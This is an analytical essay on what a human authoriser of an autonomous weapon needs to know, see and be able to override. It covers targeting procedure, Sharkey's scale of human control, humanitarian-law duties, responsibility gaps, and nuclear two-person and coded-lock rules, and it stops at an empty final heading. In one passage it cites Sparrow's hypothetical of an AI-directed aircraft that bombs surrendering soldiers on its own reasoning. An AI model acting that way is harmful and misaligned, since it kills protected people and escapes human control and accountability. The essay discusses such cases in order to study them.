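# What a human must know, see and be able to override when authorising an autonomous weapon to attack

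## How an attack is authorised and what an autonomous weapon changes

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage targets by itself once a person has activated it. Many states and institutions hold that a human must stay involved when such a weapon attacks. In practice, this involvement often consists of an authorisation, a human decision to permit a particular use of force within stated limits. The authoriser, the person who makes this decision, may be a commander at a headquarters or an operator at a screen.

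Suppose two officers look at identical screens, where software has drawn a box around a vehicle above a button marked "approve". The first officer knows which civilian trucks the sensor tends to confuse with missile launchers, looks at the road and the houses beside it, and has a few minutes to think before pressing the button. The second has eight seconds and no idea why the software drew the box, but presses it too. The two approvals look identical in the log, and both satisfy a rule that requires only "human approval". But the second is a nominal approval, because the officer lacked the knowledge, evidence and time needed to reach a different answer.

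### The steps of a planned strike

Armed forces already divide the decision to bomb a target among many people. NATO calls the process deliberate targeting when staff plan attacks on targets they know about in advance, and dynamic targeting when they compress it for targets that turn up too late to be included in the plan. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the deliberate process as a series of filters. A commander gives guidance on what sorts of target matter. Intelligence staff find candidates and work out what each one is, where it is and what it does for the enemy, while others check that the intelligence is accurate and current. A formal review then determines whether the candidate is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when it may fire, allow an attack. Staff estimate the expected civilian harm,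 match a weapon to the target and rank the target against others. Approved targets go on a prioritised list for the units that carry out strikes. Before firing, the crew must still obtain "positive identification", which means establishing that what they are about to hit is the target on the list.

Sometimes very little of this reaches the person who releases the weapon. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post by the targeting researcher Merel Ekelhof on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs, at night, under cloud and in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm (low), the recommended weapons and the aim point. In the air, the pilot finds the target by navigation. The pilot cannot see the compound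 and relies on the aircraft's systems and the people who vetted the target earlier to identify it. Because the expected civilian harm is low, the pilot may not need to ask for permission again. A computer suggests the moment of release, and the pilot presses the switch. Afterwards, the pilot has little to report, and others may have to collect more information to establish what the bombs did.

This pilot never gathers intelligence or works through a legal question. The British group Article 36, which in 2013 proposed the standard of "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, has argued that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue, without clear awareness, is not control in any substantive sense. By that test, the pilot resembles the hurried officer. Ekelhof thinks the test focuses on the wrong stage, because intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders make the critical decisions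 at many points before the aircraft takes off, and control belongs more to the organisation than to the pilot.

That seems right as a description of air forces, and it helps identify the authoriser, who in this strike is the commander who approved the compound. But the pilot can do without much knowledge only because other people examined *this* compound, judged it a lawful target and estimated the harm around it.

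### What moves to the machine

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) describes a person using a shell or a satellite-guided bomb as applying force to a "where and when", the place and time at which they believe the target to be. With an autonomous weapon, the person applies force to a "what". They supply a description of the target, and the weapon's sensors determine the place and time.

The description is the target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. It can be crude: a landmine uses weight, some anti-armour munitions use the shape of a heat source, some torpedoes use sound, and some missile-defence systems use a radar signature. A profile rarely matches exactly what the user means to hit. An anti-vehicle mine that explodes under more than 150 kilograms of pressure will also explode under a tractor. A weapon that homes in on engine heat will find civilian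 engines as readily as military ones, so whoever sends it needs to know what else in the area fits the profile.

An engagement here means an attack in which the weapon applies force once against one target. A weapon is not autonomous merely because it tracks a vehicle or steers towards one that an operator has already picked. An autonomous weapon does not need modern AI. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, entered service in 1980 and can search for, track and fire on targets without operator input. Newer weapons perform the same functions in more cluttered surroundings. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to pick out and strike targets without a radio link.

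People still choose the class of target, judge that class to be lawful, and decide where and for how long to send the weapon. The weapon then finds an individual object and compares it with the target profile, and a match takes the place of the validation and approval in a planned strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) states that users therefore do not choose, and will probably not know, which object sets off a strike or exactly when and where. When the weapon strikes a particular compound or truck, nobody has examined it, and any human judgement about it was made earlier, about the class it belongs to.

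Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets but leave the attack itself to people, are legally distinct from autonomous weapons. Israel's Habsora, for instance, reportedly cross-references telephone, imagery and location data to suggest targets to analysts. Sari distinguishes the two by physical effect. A decision-support system produces assessments and recommendations, and at least one human decision comes between its output and any violence. On this view, the rules on weapons do not apply to it as they do to an autonomous weapon. The legal distinction is clear, but it is less reassuring when the approver's role has shrunk to confirming what the software proposes, which Sari acknowledges can happen. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

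### Degrees of human involvement

Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons, adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machinery. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes five levels:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets, and a human chooses among them.
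3. Software selects a target, and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and the attack goes ahead unless a human vetoes it within a short time.
5. Software selects the target and attacks with no human involvement.

Sharkey regards level 1 as the ideal and would accept level 2 if the human has the time and quiet to deliberate. He rejects the other levels. His rejection of level 3 may surprise readers, because most people picture a human approving each attack when they hear that a human stays in charge. He rejects it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, without checking for oneself. He also objects to level 4 because letting an attack proceed unless a human stops it reverses the law's presumptions in favour of civilians.

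Others use the same scale but accept less human control. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini make levels 1 and 2 the default. They would also let a human approve targets selected by a machine if people have mapped those targets beforehand, and let a human supervise, with a veto, systems such as Phalanx that defend occupied sites and vehicles. They rule out only level 5 altogether. The disagreement is partly about what can be learned from a level. The scale records who acts and in what order but not how well the human judged, so both officers with the "approve" button are at level 3.

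Three looser terms describe the same levels. A human is "in the loop" if each attack needs a human act, as at levels 1 to 3. A human "on the loop" watches and can override the weapon, which is roughly level 4. Override means any power to refuse, stop, redirect or disable the weapon against its own selection. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the usual definition of "out of the loop", in which the weapon selects targets and delivers force "without any human input or interaction".

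The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself, and an "operator-supervised" one also lets an operator step in and end an engagement. These definitions may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

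The labels describe how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that Anduril makes and markets with an operator "on the loop". According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, however, an operator makes the final decision on each target.

### Three duties and the people they bind

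International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its duties apply to every attack, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, states them most fully.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. It binds the parties to a conflict at all times, and through them everyone who fights for them. Some objects, such as warships, are military by nature, but a house becomes a military objective only through how the enemy uses it. The ICRC doubts that a generalised target profile can capture such use.

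Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test concerns what the attacker could expect at the time, not the harm that actually results. Article 57 of the Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching one that would fail this test.

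The same people must take precautions before an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose means and methods of attack that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. The duty to verify is part of customary law, so it also binds states outside the treaty.

None of these duties falls on the weapon. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) records provisional agreement on this point. The phrase "plan or decide" is broad enough to cover both the staff who prepare a strike and the commander who approves it. With an autonomous weapon, the difficulty is when to carry out these duties. The ICRC wants the people who launch the weapon to assess every possible strike before they activate it. Sari replies that the duty to verify applies to the actual object of attack, so nobody can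 fully meet it while that object is still unknown.

### One munition, two ways to authorise it

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area looking for something to strike. In a hypothetical attack, one searches a five-by-five-kilometre area for 60 minutes, using a target profile that describes air-defence vehicles. Loitering munitions commonly destroy themselves when they strike, but this one carries four small charges and may make up to four engagements.

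In version A, a human approves only the launch. The authoriser sets the area, the hour, the profile and the limit of four, and the munition attacks whatever matches. In version B, the munition searches in the same way, but it reports each match and waits for a human to approve or refuse that engagement.

Neither version is far-fetched. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, flies into a set area, compares radar emissions with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further confirmation, much as in version A. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, used an anti-armour loitering munition as one of the scenarios in an exercise on how to regulate such weapons. The steps of the F-16 strike fall to different hands in the two versions:

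| Step | F-16 strike | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Intelligence staff locate the compound | The munition searches the area | The munition searches the area |
| Identify | Staff establish what the compound is; the pilot relies on them | The munition matches an object to the profile | The munition proposes a match; a human can check it |
| Assess expected civilian harm | Staff estimate it for this compound | People estimate it before launch, for the whole area and hour | People estimate it before launch and can look again at each target |
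| Approve | A commander approves this target | A human approves the launch, once | A human approves the launch, then each engagement |
| Release | The pilot presses the switch | The munition strikes on a match | The munition strikes after approval |
| Assess the result | The pilot reports; others add to it | People review whatever data or later imagery they have | People review whatever data or later imagery they have |

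Version A is at level 5 on Sharkey's scale, or level 4 if a working radio link gives someone a short time to veto each strike. Version B is at level 3. Under the American definitions, version A is autonomous because "air-defence vehicles" describes a class of target rather than a particular group of vehicles. Version B is semi-autonomous, even if it has the same airframe, sensors and software.

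## What human authorisation is supposed to achieve

In version B of the loitering munition, an officer approves each engagement, whereas in version A nobody does. Whether approval makes version B any better depends on its purpose. To catch software errors, the officer needs a clear view of the vehicle, but if the purpose is for someone to answer for the strike, the officer needs to understand the weapon and its risks and may not need to see the vehicle.

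Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, give the human three functions. As a "fail-safe actor", the human prevents a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. As an "accountability attractor", the human meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a moral agent, not an artefact, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They consider control meaningful only if the human always performs all three functions.

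Their fail-safe function combines two jobs, noticing software mistakes and judging whether an attack would be lawful. Even if a perfect sensor made no mistakes, somebody would still have to judge whether to strike a launcher it had correctly located beside a school. Separating these jobs gives four purposes, each of which rests on its own argument.

### Catching machine errors

1. Recognition software sometimes matches the wrong object to the target profile.
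2. People make different mistakes from software, so a person who checks the matches will notice some of the wrong ones.
3. A person who notices a wrong match and can refuse the strike prevents the harm.
4. Therefore a human should check each match before the weapon strikes.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini defend it by citing what AI researchers call the semantic gap, the difference between how machines and people perceive the world. Researchers trying to fool recognition software got it to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that hardly any person would make. Software has improved a great deal since those tests, but the argument requires only that machines and people make different kinds of errors.

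The check fails if the person's evidence comes from the same source as the error. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons for friend and foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot has nothing to compare it with. An officer in version B who sees only a box around a vehicle has the same problem.

People can also make mistakes when their sources are separate. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position, and Ramos authorised fire. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) suggests that software that could flag contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome. Here the software would check the human, but the same argument applies, because a second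 check helps if it can fail differently from the first.

### Making the legal judgement

1. The law places the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions on the people who plan or decide on an attack.
2. Proportionality requires them to weigh expected harm against expected advantage.
3. Nobody can do that without facts about the attack in question.
4. Therefore a person who has those facts must make the judgement before the weapon strikes.

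Some critics add that software could never do the weighing. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser hold that no set of rules can capture moral reasoning, a view that *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects. Ramos makes a related point from experience. A figure at an upstairs window may be hanging out washing or preparing to fire. Soldiers infer which from context and behaviour, whereas software compares pixels with learned patterns. It is unclear how far software will close this gap, but the legal argument does not depend on the answer, because Premise 1 is about who owes the duty, and the commander still owes it however good the software becomes.

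The argument leaves open when the person must judge. The philosopher Susanne Burri, whose view Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, would let a conscientious commander send an autonomous weapon wherever it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. A commander who sent it anywhere else would be responsible for the result. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that commanders often cannot know enough to judge where the weapon can do this.

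They borrow a test of control from another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. To pass, the commander must be confident that the battlefield still resembles their picture of it at launch. That confidence may be reasonable for an hour over empty desert, but in a town the enemy can drive a radar vehicle up to a hospital ten minutes after launch. The same munition in version A can therefore satisfy the legal argument in one place and fail it in another.

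### Keeping someone responsible

A responsibility gap exists when a weapon causes a wrongful death and nobody can fairly be blamed for it. Sparrow gives the example of an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. No sensor has failed. The system had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. His argument runs roughly as follows:

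1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot answer for this attack if they disclosed the system's limits, or if they could not predict what it would learn to do.
3. The commander cannot answer for it if the commander's orders did not determine which target the machine chose.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because that would require the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer.
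5. Therefore it is unethical to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to be blamed themselves.

Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than its reputation suggests. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were like long-range artillery, where whoever fires accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place and is responsible for the result. A munition that compares heat and shape with a stored profile seems closer to artillery than to the aircraft he imagined. If the authoriser in version A sends it over a busy road with a profile that also fits lorries, it is clear enough that the authoriser is responsible.

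*The Start Button Problem* (2025) extends this reasoning to advanced AI. It argues that the commander remained in control and can be blamed, because the commander chose whether to activate the weapon and nothing would have happened otherwise. This shows that the commander could have prevented the death by never launching, but not that the commander could have foreseen it, and war-crimes law generally requires intent or knowledge. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect commanders to plead that a bizarre recognition error broke the link between order and outcome, and engineers to plead that their part was small. A court might then be unable to convict anyone. They do not think compensation from the state would fill the gap, because it would repair the loss but not condemn the wrong as a criminal trial does.

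A recent strike shows how hard it is to find a clear case in which no human is responsible. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), human operators directed the drone to the station, and its software then appears to have picked the target, probably propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and doubts that courts would convict a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. But people chose to send an experimental weapon with no control link to a petrol station where bystanders were likely, and they are responsible for that choice in the ordinary way. It would be harder to prove that they intended these three deaths,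 but the same would be true if they had fired an unguided rocket.

By contrast, after his mistake Ramos immediately told a superior that the decision and the responsibility were his, and he could explain what the evidence had been and why it had seemed sufficient. The authorisation meant that someone could answer for the error, even though it did not prevent it.

### Respecting the person attacked

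1. Even in war, soldiers must recognise the people they attack as persons.
2. Killing is compatible with this recognition only if someone decides to take the life and accepts responsibility for doing so.
3. A weapon that compares sensor readings with a profile makes no such decision.
4. Therefore a human must decide on the attack.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow writes that without a person responsible for the killing, we treat the enemy "like vermin", and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it. He returned to the argument in *Robots and Respect*, conceding that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves has weaker foundations than critics have sometimes claimed, though he still thinks it is strong enough to justify a ban.

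Burri thinks a machine that follows an algorithm does not disrespect the people it attacks, just as a lion does not disrespect its prey by hunting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this view reduces the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A soldier with a lawful target in view can still decide to spare it.

The harder problem is that premise 2 does not settle whether the decision must concern an individual. The F-16 pilot bombs a compound without knowing who is inside. If that is respectful enough, a decision about air-defence crews in a particular area during a particular hour may be too, and version A passes. If it is not, the argument rules out much of conventional warfare as well as autonomous weapons. Sparrow accepts part of this consequence. He thinks using anti-personnel mines is disrespectful because nobody takes responsibility for who dies.

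### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions that any weapon under human control must meet. The conditions apply to the whole system, including the operators, their screens and the munition.

- **Tracking:** the system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many devices stand between the person and the effect.
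- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold those effects against them.

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would change with the facts. A method for detecting children at a target tracks their presence if it would report them when they were there and not when they were absent. A method that has been right so far may still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a program that reliably told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a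 wolf.

Suppose that 40 minutes into the munition's flight, a school bus stops beside an air-defence vehicle. The authoriser would call off the strike if they knew. In version A, the profile describes only the vehicle, so the munition strikes whether or not the bus is there, and tracking fails. Over a desert where no bus could appear, the same munition might satisfy the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can secure tracking by controlling the surroundings, much as separate lanes would help a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists.

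In version B, the result depends on what the officer can see and how much time they have. An officer who can see the bus and has time to think refuses, so the system as a whole tracks the reason for refusing. If the officer has eight seconds and sees only a box on the screen, they approve whether or not the bus is there. A nominal approval can therefore be recognised more precisely as one that would have been given even if the facts that mattered had been different.

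Tracing can fail even if everyone involved is conscientious. Suppose the engineers know that the profile confuses truck-mounted cranes with missile launchers, but consider the commander responsible for how the weapon is used. The commander accepts that responsibility but believes the profile is reliable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case like this and conclude that there is a responsibility gap, because no one person both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. Version B does not help if nobody has told the approving officer about the cranes.

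An attack can satisfy both the tracking and tracing conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon against a town can meet both conditions, but is guilty of a crime.

### Why a signature does not close the gap

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure of an automated system over which they had little control. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

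One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that remained full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made mistakes, but designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

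A fatal 2018 crash in Arizona is closer to the supervision of a weapon. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The local police chief still suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

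People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and the press and the lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that months of inquiry came before the publicity, and that the technicians could not have seen the fault. An officer in version B is more likely to be blamed, because the approval makes it look as if they *could* have seen the problem. Elish's evidence is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but she argues that these perceptions can influence official reports and the law.

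An approval on record can therefore conceal a responsibility gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes four kinds of gap, which it takes from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In moral and public accountability gaps, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody was in a position to prevent it. The hurried officer's signature closes none of these gaps, because the officer could not have known better, cannot explain why the software drew the box and had no real chance to stop the strike. The signature only gives investigators a name to start with. Punishing the officer anyway would satisfy the demand that someone be held to account, but Sparrow calls that a grave injustice.

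### If the machine errs less than the person

The strongest argument against requiring human approval is that it could lead to more victims. Suppose a munition choosing its own targets would strike the wrong object 2 times in 100, while officers choosing targets would do so 6 times in 100. Requiring officers to choose would then cause four more wrongful strikes in every hundred, and the people killed in them would not benefit from a human having made the decision.

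In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin gives reasons to expect such numbers. He points out that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself, feels no fear or anger, and can carry better sensors and combine information faster than a person. He adds that people under stress bend new evidence to fit what they already expect, which a robot need not do.

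Arkin compares this with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and fewer than half would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* concludes that there may be a moral imperative to use robots if they can follow the law better than people. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, also defends autonomous weapons.

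The objection needs adjusting for version B, where the officer can only refuse what the software proposes and so cannot add a wrongful strike. Requiring approval can still lead to deaths, because officers may refuse correct targets. If the software proposes 100 targets, of which 2 are wrong, and the officers refuse 1 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones, they prevent one wrongful strike but leave ten air-defence vehicles in action, and people may die as a result. Waiting for an answer also takes time and needs a radio link that the enemy can jam. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that these pressures would lead armed forces to drop human approval.

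One reply is that machines are not yet good enough. In 2010 Arkin himself wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed, and he listed the ability to distinguish combatants from noncombatants among the unsolved problems. This reply weakens as software improves, and it now has to be argued separately for each setting. Ramos opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat but accepts that they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

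The survey is also weaker support than it looks, because the mistreatment it counted was hitting or kicking people and needlessly damaging property. That is evidence about angry troops at close quarters, but little evidence of how well an officer at a screen would identify a vehicle.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a better average does not mean a better result in every situation. If people and software fail in different ways, the two together may do better than either alone. This is a good reason for human approval only where the approval catches errors.

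They also argue that the duties to protect civilians, preserve criminal responsibility and respect human dignity matter more than a comparison of outcomes. That seems too hasty if many more people would die under an approval rule, because those people have claims too. Outcomes also extend beyond the single strike. Critics warn that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start, and Sparrow argues that armies would fight far worse if nobody could identify those responsible for war crimes.

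The objection weakens some of the four purposes more than others. The case for human approval as a way to catch errors depends entirely on how many errors approvals catch and how many deaths they lead to. If they catch few errors and lead to many deaths, this purpose becomes a reason to drop them. The need for a legal judgement remains, because people owe the legal duties even if software has the better record. But a commander who can foresee conditions well enough before launch can make that judgement then, without approving every engagement. One could argue that the law should change if software protects civilians better, since protecting them is its purpose, but the current duties apply until it does.

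A low error rate weakens the responsibility argument for human authorisation least, because it does not settle who answers for the deaths that still occur. The argument from respect also holds, since it never depended on the number of errors, but it seems unlikely to outweigh a large difference in the number of people killed.

### What each purpose requires

A nominal approval serves none of the four purposes. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, say what a better one would take: training in the weapon's limits, information in a form that people can absorb, and an explanation of why the software proposes a target. The authoriser also needs time to use all this and the power to act on it. How much of each they need depends on the purpose:

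| Purpose | Knowledge | Evidence | Time | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching machine errors | Which objects the software tends to confuse with the target | A current view of the object that does not depend on the software's match | Enough to check each match | Essential: power to refuse or stop each strike |
| Making the legal judgement | The weapon's effects, the law and the military value of the target | Current facts about the target and the civilians near it | Enough to weigh harm against advantage, before launch if conditions are stable | Needed if the facts may change after approval |
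| Keeping someone responsible | The weapon's capabilities and likely failures, and the fact that the authoriser will answer for them | Enough to foresee the main risks and explain the decision afterwards | Enough to make refusal a real option | Power to refuse the launch, and to stop later strikes if the authoriser is to answer for each one |
| Respecting the person attacked | That the attack may kill people, and who they are likely to be | Enough to consider them as people; critics disagree on whether this means each individual | Enough to consider sparing them | Power to spare a lawful target |

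## Two-person and twin-key authorisation of nuclear weapons

Since the 1950s the United States has built up rules, locks, codes and keys that stop any officer from using a nuclear weapon alone. These are the most elaborate authorisation procedures for any kind of weapon, which makes them an obvious model for autonomous weapons. Requiring a second officer with a second key to launch a loitering munition might improve the authorisation, depending on what that officer can check.

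A person who receives an order to attack can ask four questions about it:

1. Is the order genuine? It may be a forgery, or someone may have altered it on the way.
2. Is the sender entitled to give it? A general can send a genuine order that only a president may give.
3. Is the attack lawful? It must satisfy distinction, proportionality and precautions.
4. Is it wise? A lawful order from the right person may still rest on a false warning, or start a war that nobody can win.

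A crew in a sealed bunker can use codes to check that an order is genuine and that its sender is entitled to give it. To judge whether the attack is lawful or wise, someone needs facts that codes cannot provide about the target, the civilians near it and the war.

### The always/never problem

Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, describes an "always/never" problem. Political leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when they order an attack and never work otherwise, even if there is an accident, a theft or a disobedient officer. These aims conflict. A coded lock that stops a rogue crew will also stop a loyal one if everybody who knows the code has died in an attack on the capital.

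Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all made retaliation more certain by trusting people further down the chain of command. British missile submarines can fire without a code from shore, because a surprise attack on London could kill everyone able to send one. After such an attack, the captain would open a safe and read a handwritten letter of instructions from the prime minister. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that by most accounts would let duty officers in a protected bunker launch the surviving missiles if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had gone silent.

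Feaver's "never" covers only attacks that no authorised person has ordered. A president's foolish order falls under "always", so it would be carried out even if the procedures met both requirements perfectly.

The loitering munition raises the same conflict on a small scale. If its radio link is jammed, version B, which needs an officer to approve each engagement, circles but cannot attack. Version A keeps attacking, even if its commander has just learned of a reason to call it off.

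### The two-person rule

The two-person rule applies long before anyone orders an attack. It is meant to stop anyone alone with a nuclear weapon from making a mistake or doing something to it without permission, according to the 2013 regulation *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, as summarised in *The President and the Bomb*. Units that handle the weapons mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present for any task.

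The U.S. Air Force requires both members of a two-person team to be certified as reliable, to have completed safety training, to know the safety requirements of the task and to be able to detect a wrong act promptly. A guard who does not know which cable a technician should be disconnecting therefore does not count as the second person, however closely the guard watches. The rule has an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people or the weapon, but a war exercise is not an emergency.

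Such rules can fail when people do not know that the weapons they are handling are nuclear. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota unknowingly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several teams should have inspected the missiles along the way, but they skipped checks or assumed that others had done them. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours that the warheads were missing.

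### Coded locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in *What is a PAL* that it should stop terrorists with a stolen bomb, deranged American officers, and allies who want to use the weapon for their own purposes.

The immediate reason for the locks was that allied aircraft in Europe were carrying American bombs. By the early 1960s, these aircraft stood on alert. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* recounts that a congressional committee worried the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to the locks, arguing that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, but in June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy them for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. His order, The White House's *Permissive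 Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covered weapons for American forces as well as allied forces.

A permissive action link (PAL) unlocks a weapon for anyone who has the code, so it protects the weapon only while the code is secret. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because it feared that real codes would slow a launch. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable the missiles.

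Locks are one part of what the American military calls use control, along with procedures, guards and safety rules. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) gives the purpose as preventing anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon "except when directed by competent authority". That standard concerns who gave the direction, so a crew can meet it while carrying out an unlawful attack.

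### From the president to the launch keys

An American nuclear attack starts with the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, the president can choose a prepared plan from a book in the "football", a case that a military aide always keeps near the president, or ask for a new plan if there is time. The president then proves their identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card called the "biscuit". Finally, Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, prepares the weapons for the chosen plan.

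The card is a weak point because it can be lost. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs until 2001, wrote in his memoirs that it once went missing for months under President Clinton. During that time, the president would have been entitled to order an attack but might have struggled to prove his authority.

The best-known launch crews are those of the US Minuteman missiles, who work in pairs in underground launch control centres. When an order arrives, the two officers decode it and compare it with sealed codes from a safe that neither can open alone. If the codes match, they turn their keys at the same moment. *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

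The missiles normally launch only after a second launch centre, where two more officers have gone through the same steps, sends a matching command. Other crews in the squadron can cancel a command they believe is unauthorised. According to public accounts, a command from a single centre can still take effect after a delay if nobody cancels it. This allows one surviving crew to retaliate, and the delay gives other crews time to stop a rogue launch.

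So four officers normally have to act before a Minuteman leaves its silo. That makes a launch by a madman or a forger very difficult. It does much less to stop a bad order, because all four officers check the same message against codes from the same authority. The order identifies a prepared plan, but the crews can't learn from it what is happening at the target, who lives nearby or why the president wants to attack.

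The crews also cannot ask for a smaller attack or spare one of the targets. They can only comply or refuse, and a refusal may not prevent the launch because other centres can launch the same missiles. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

The crews can work with so little knowledge because planners have already studied the place the weapon will hit, as they have for the F-16 pilot who bombs a compound under cloud. Nobody can do this for version A of the munition, because it finds its own targets. If two officers had to turn keys to launch it, both could confirm that the order was genuine, but nobody would have looked at the vehicle it goes on to destroy.

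### Thor and the second government

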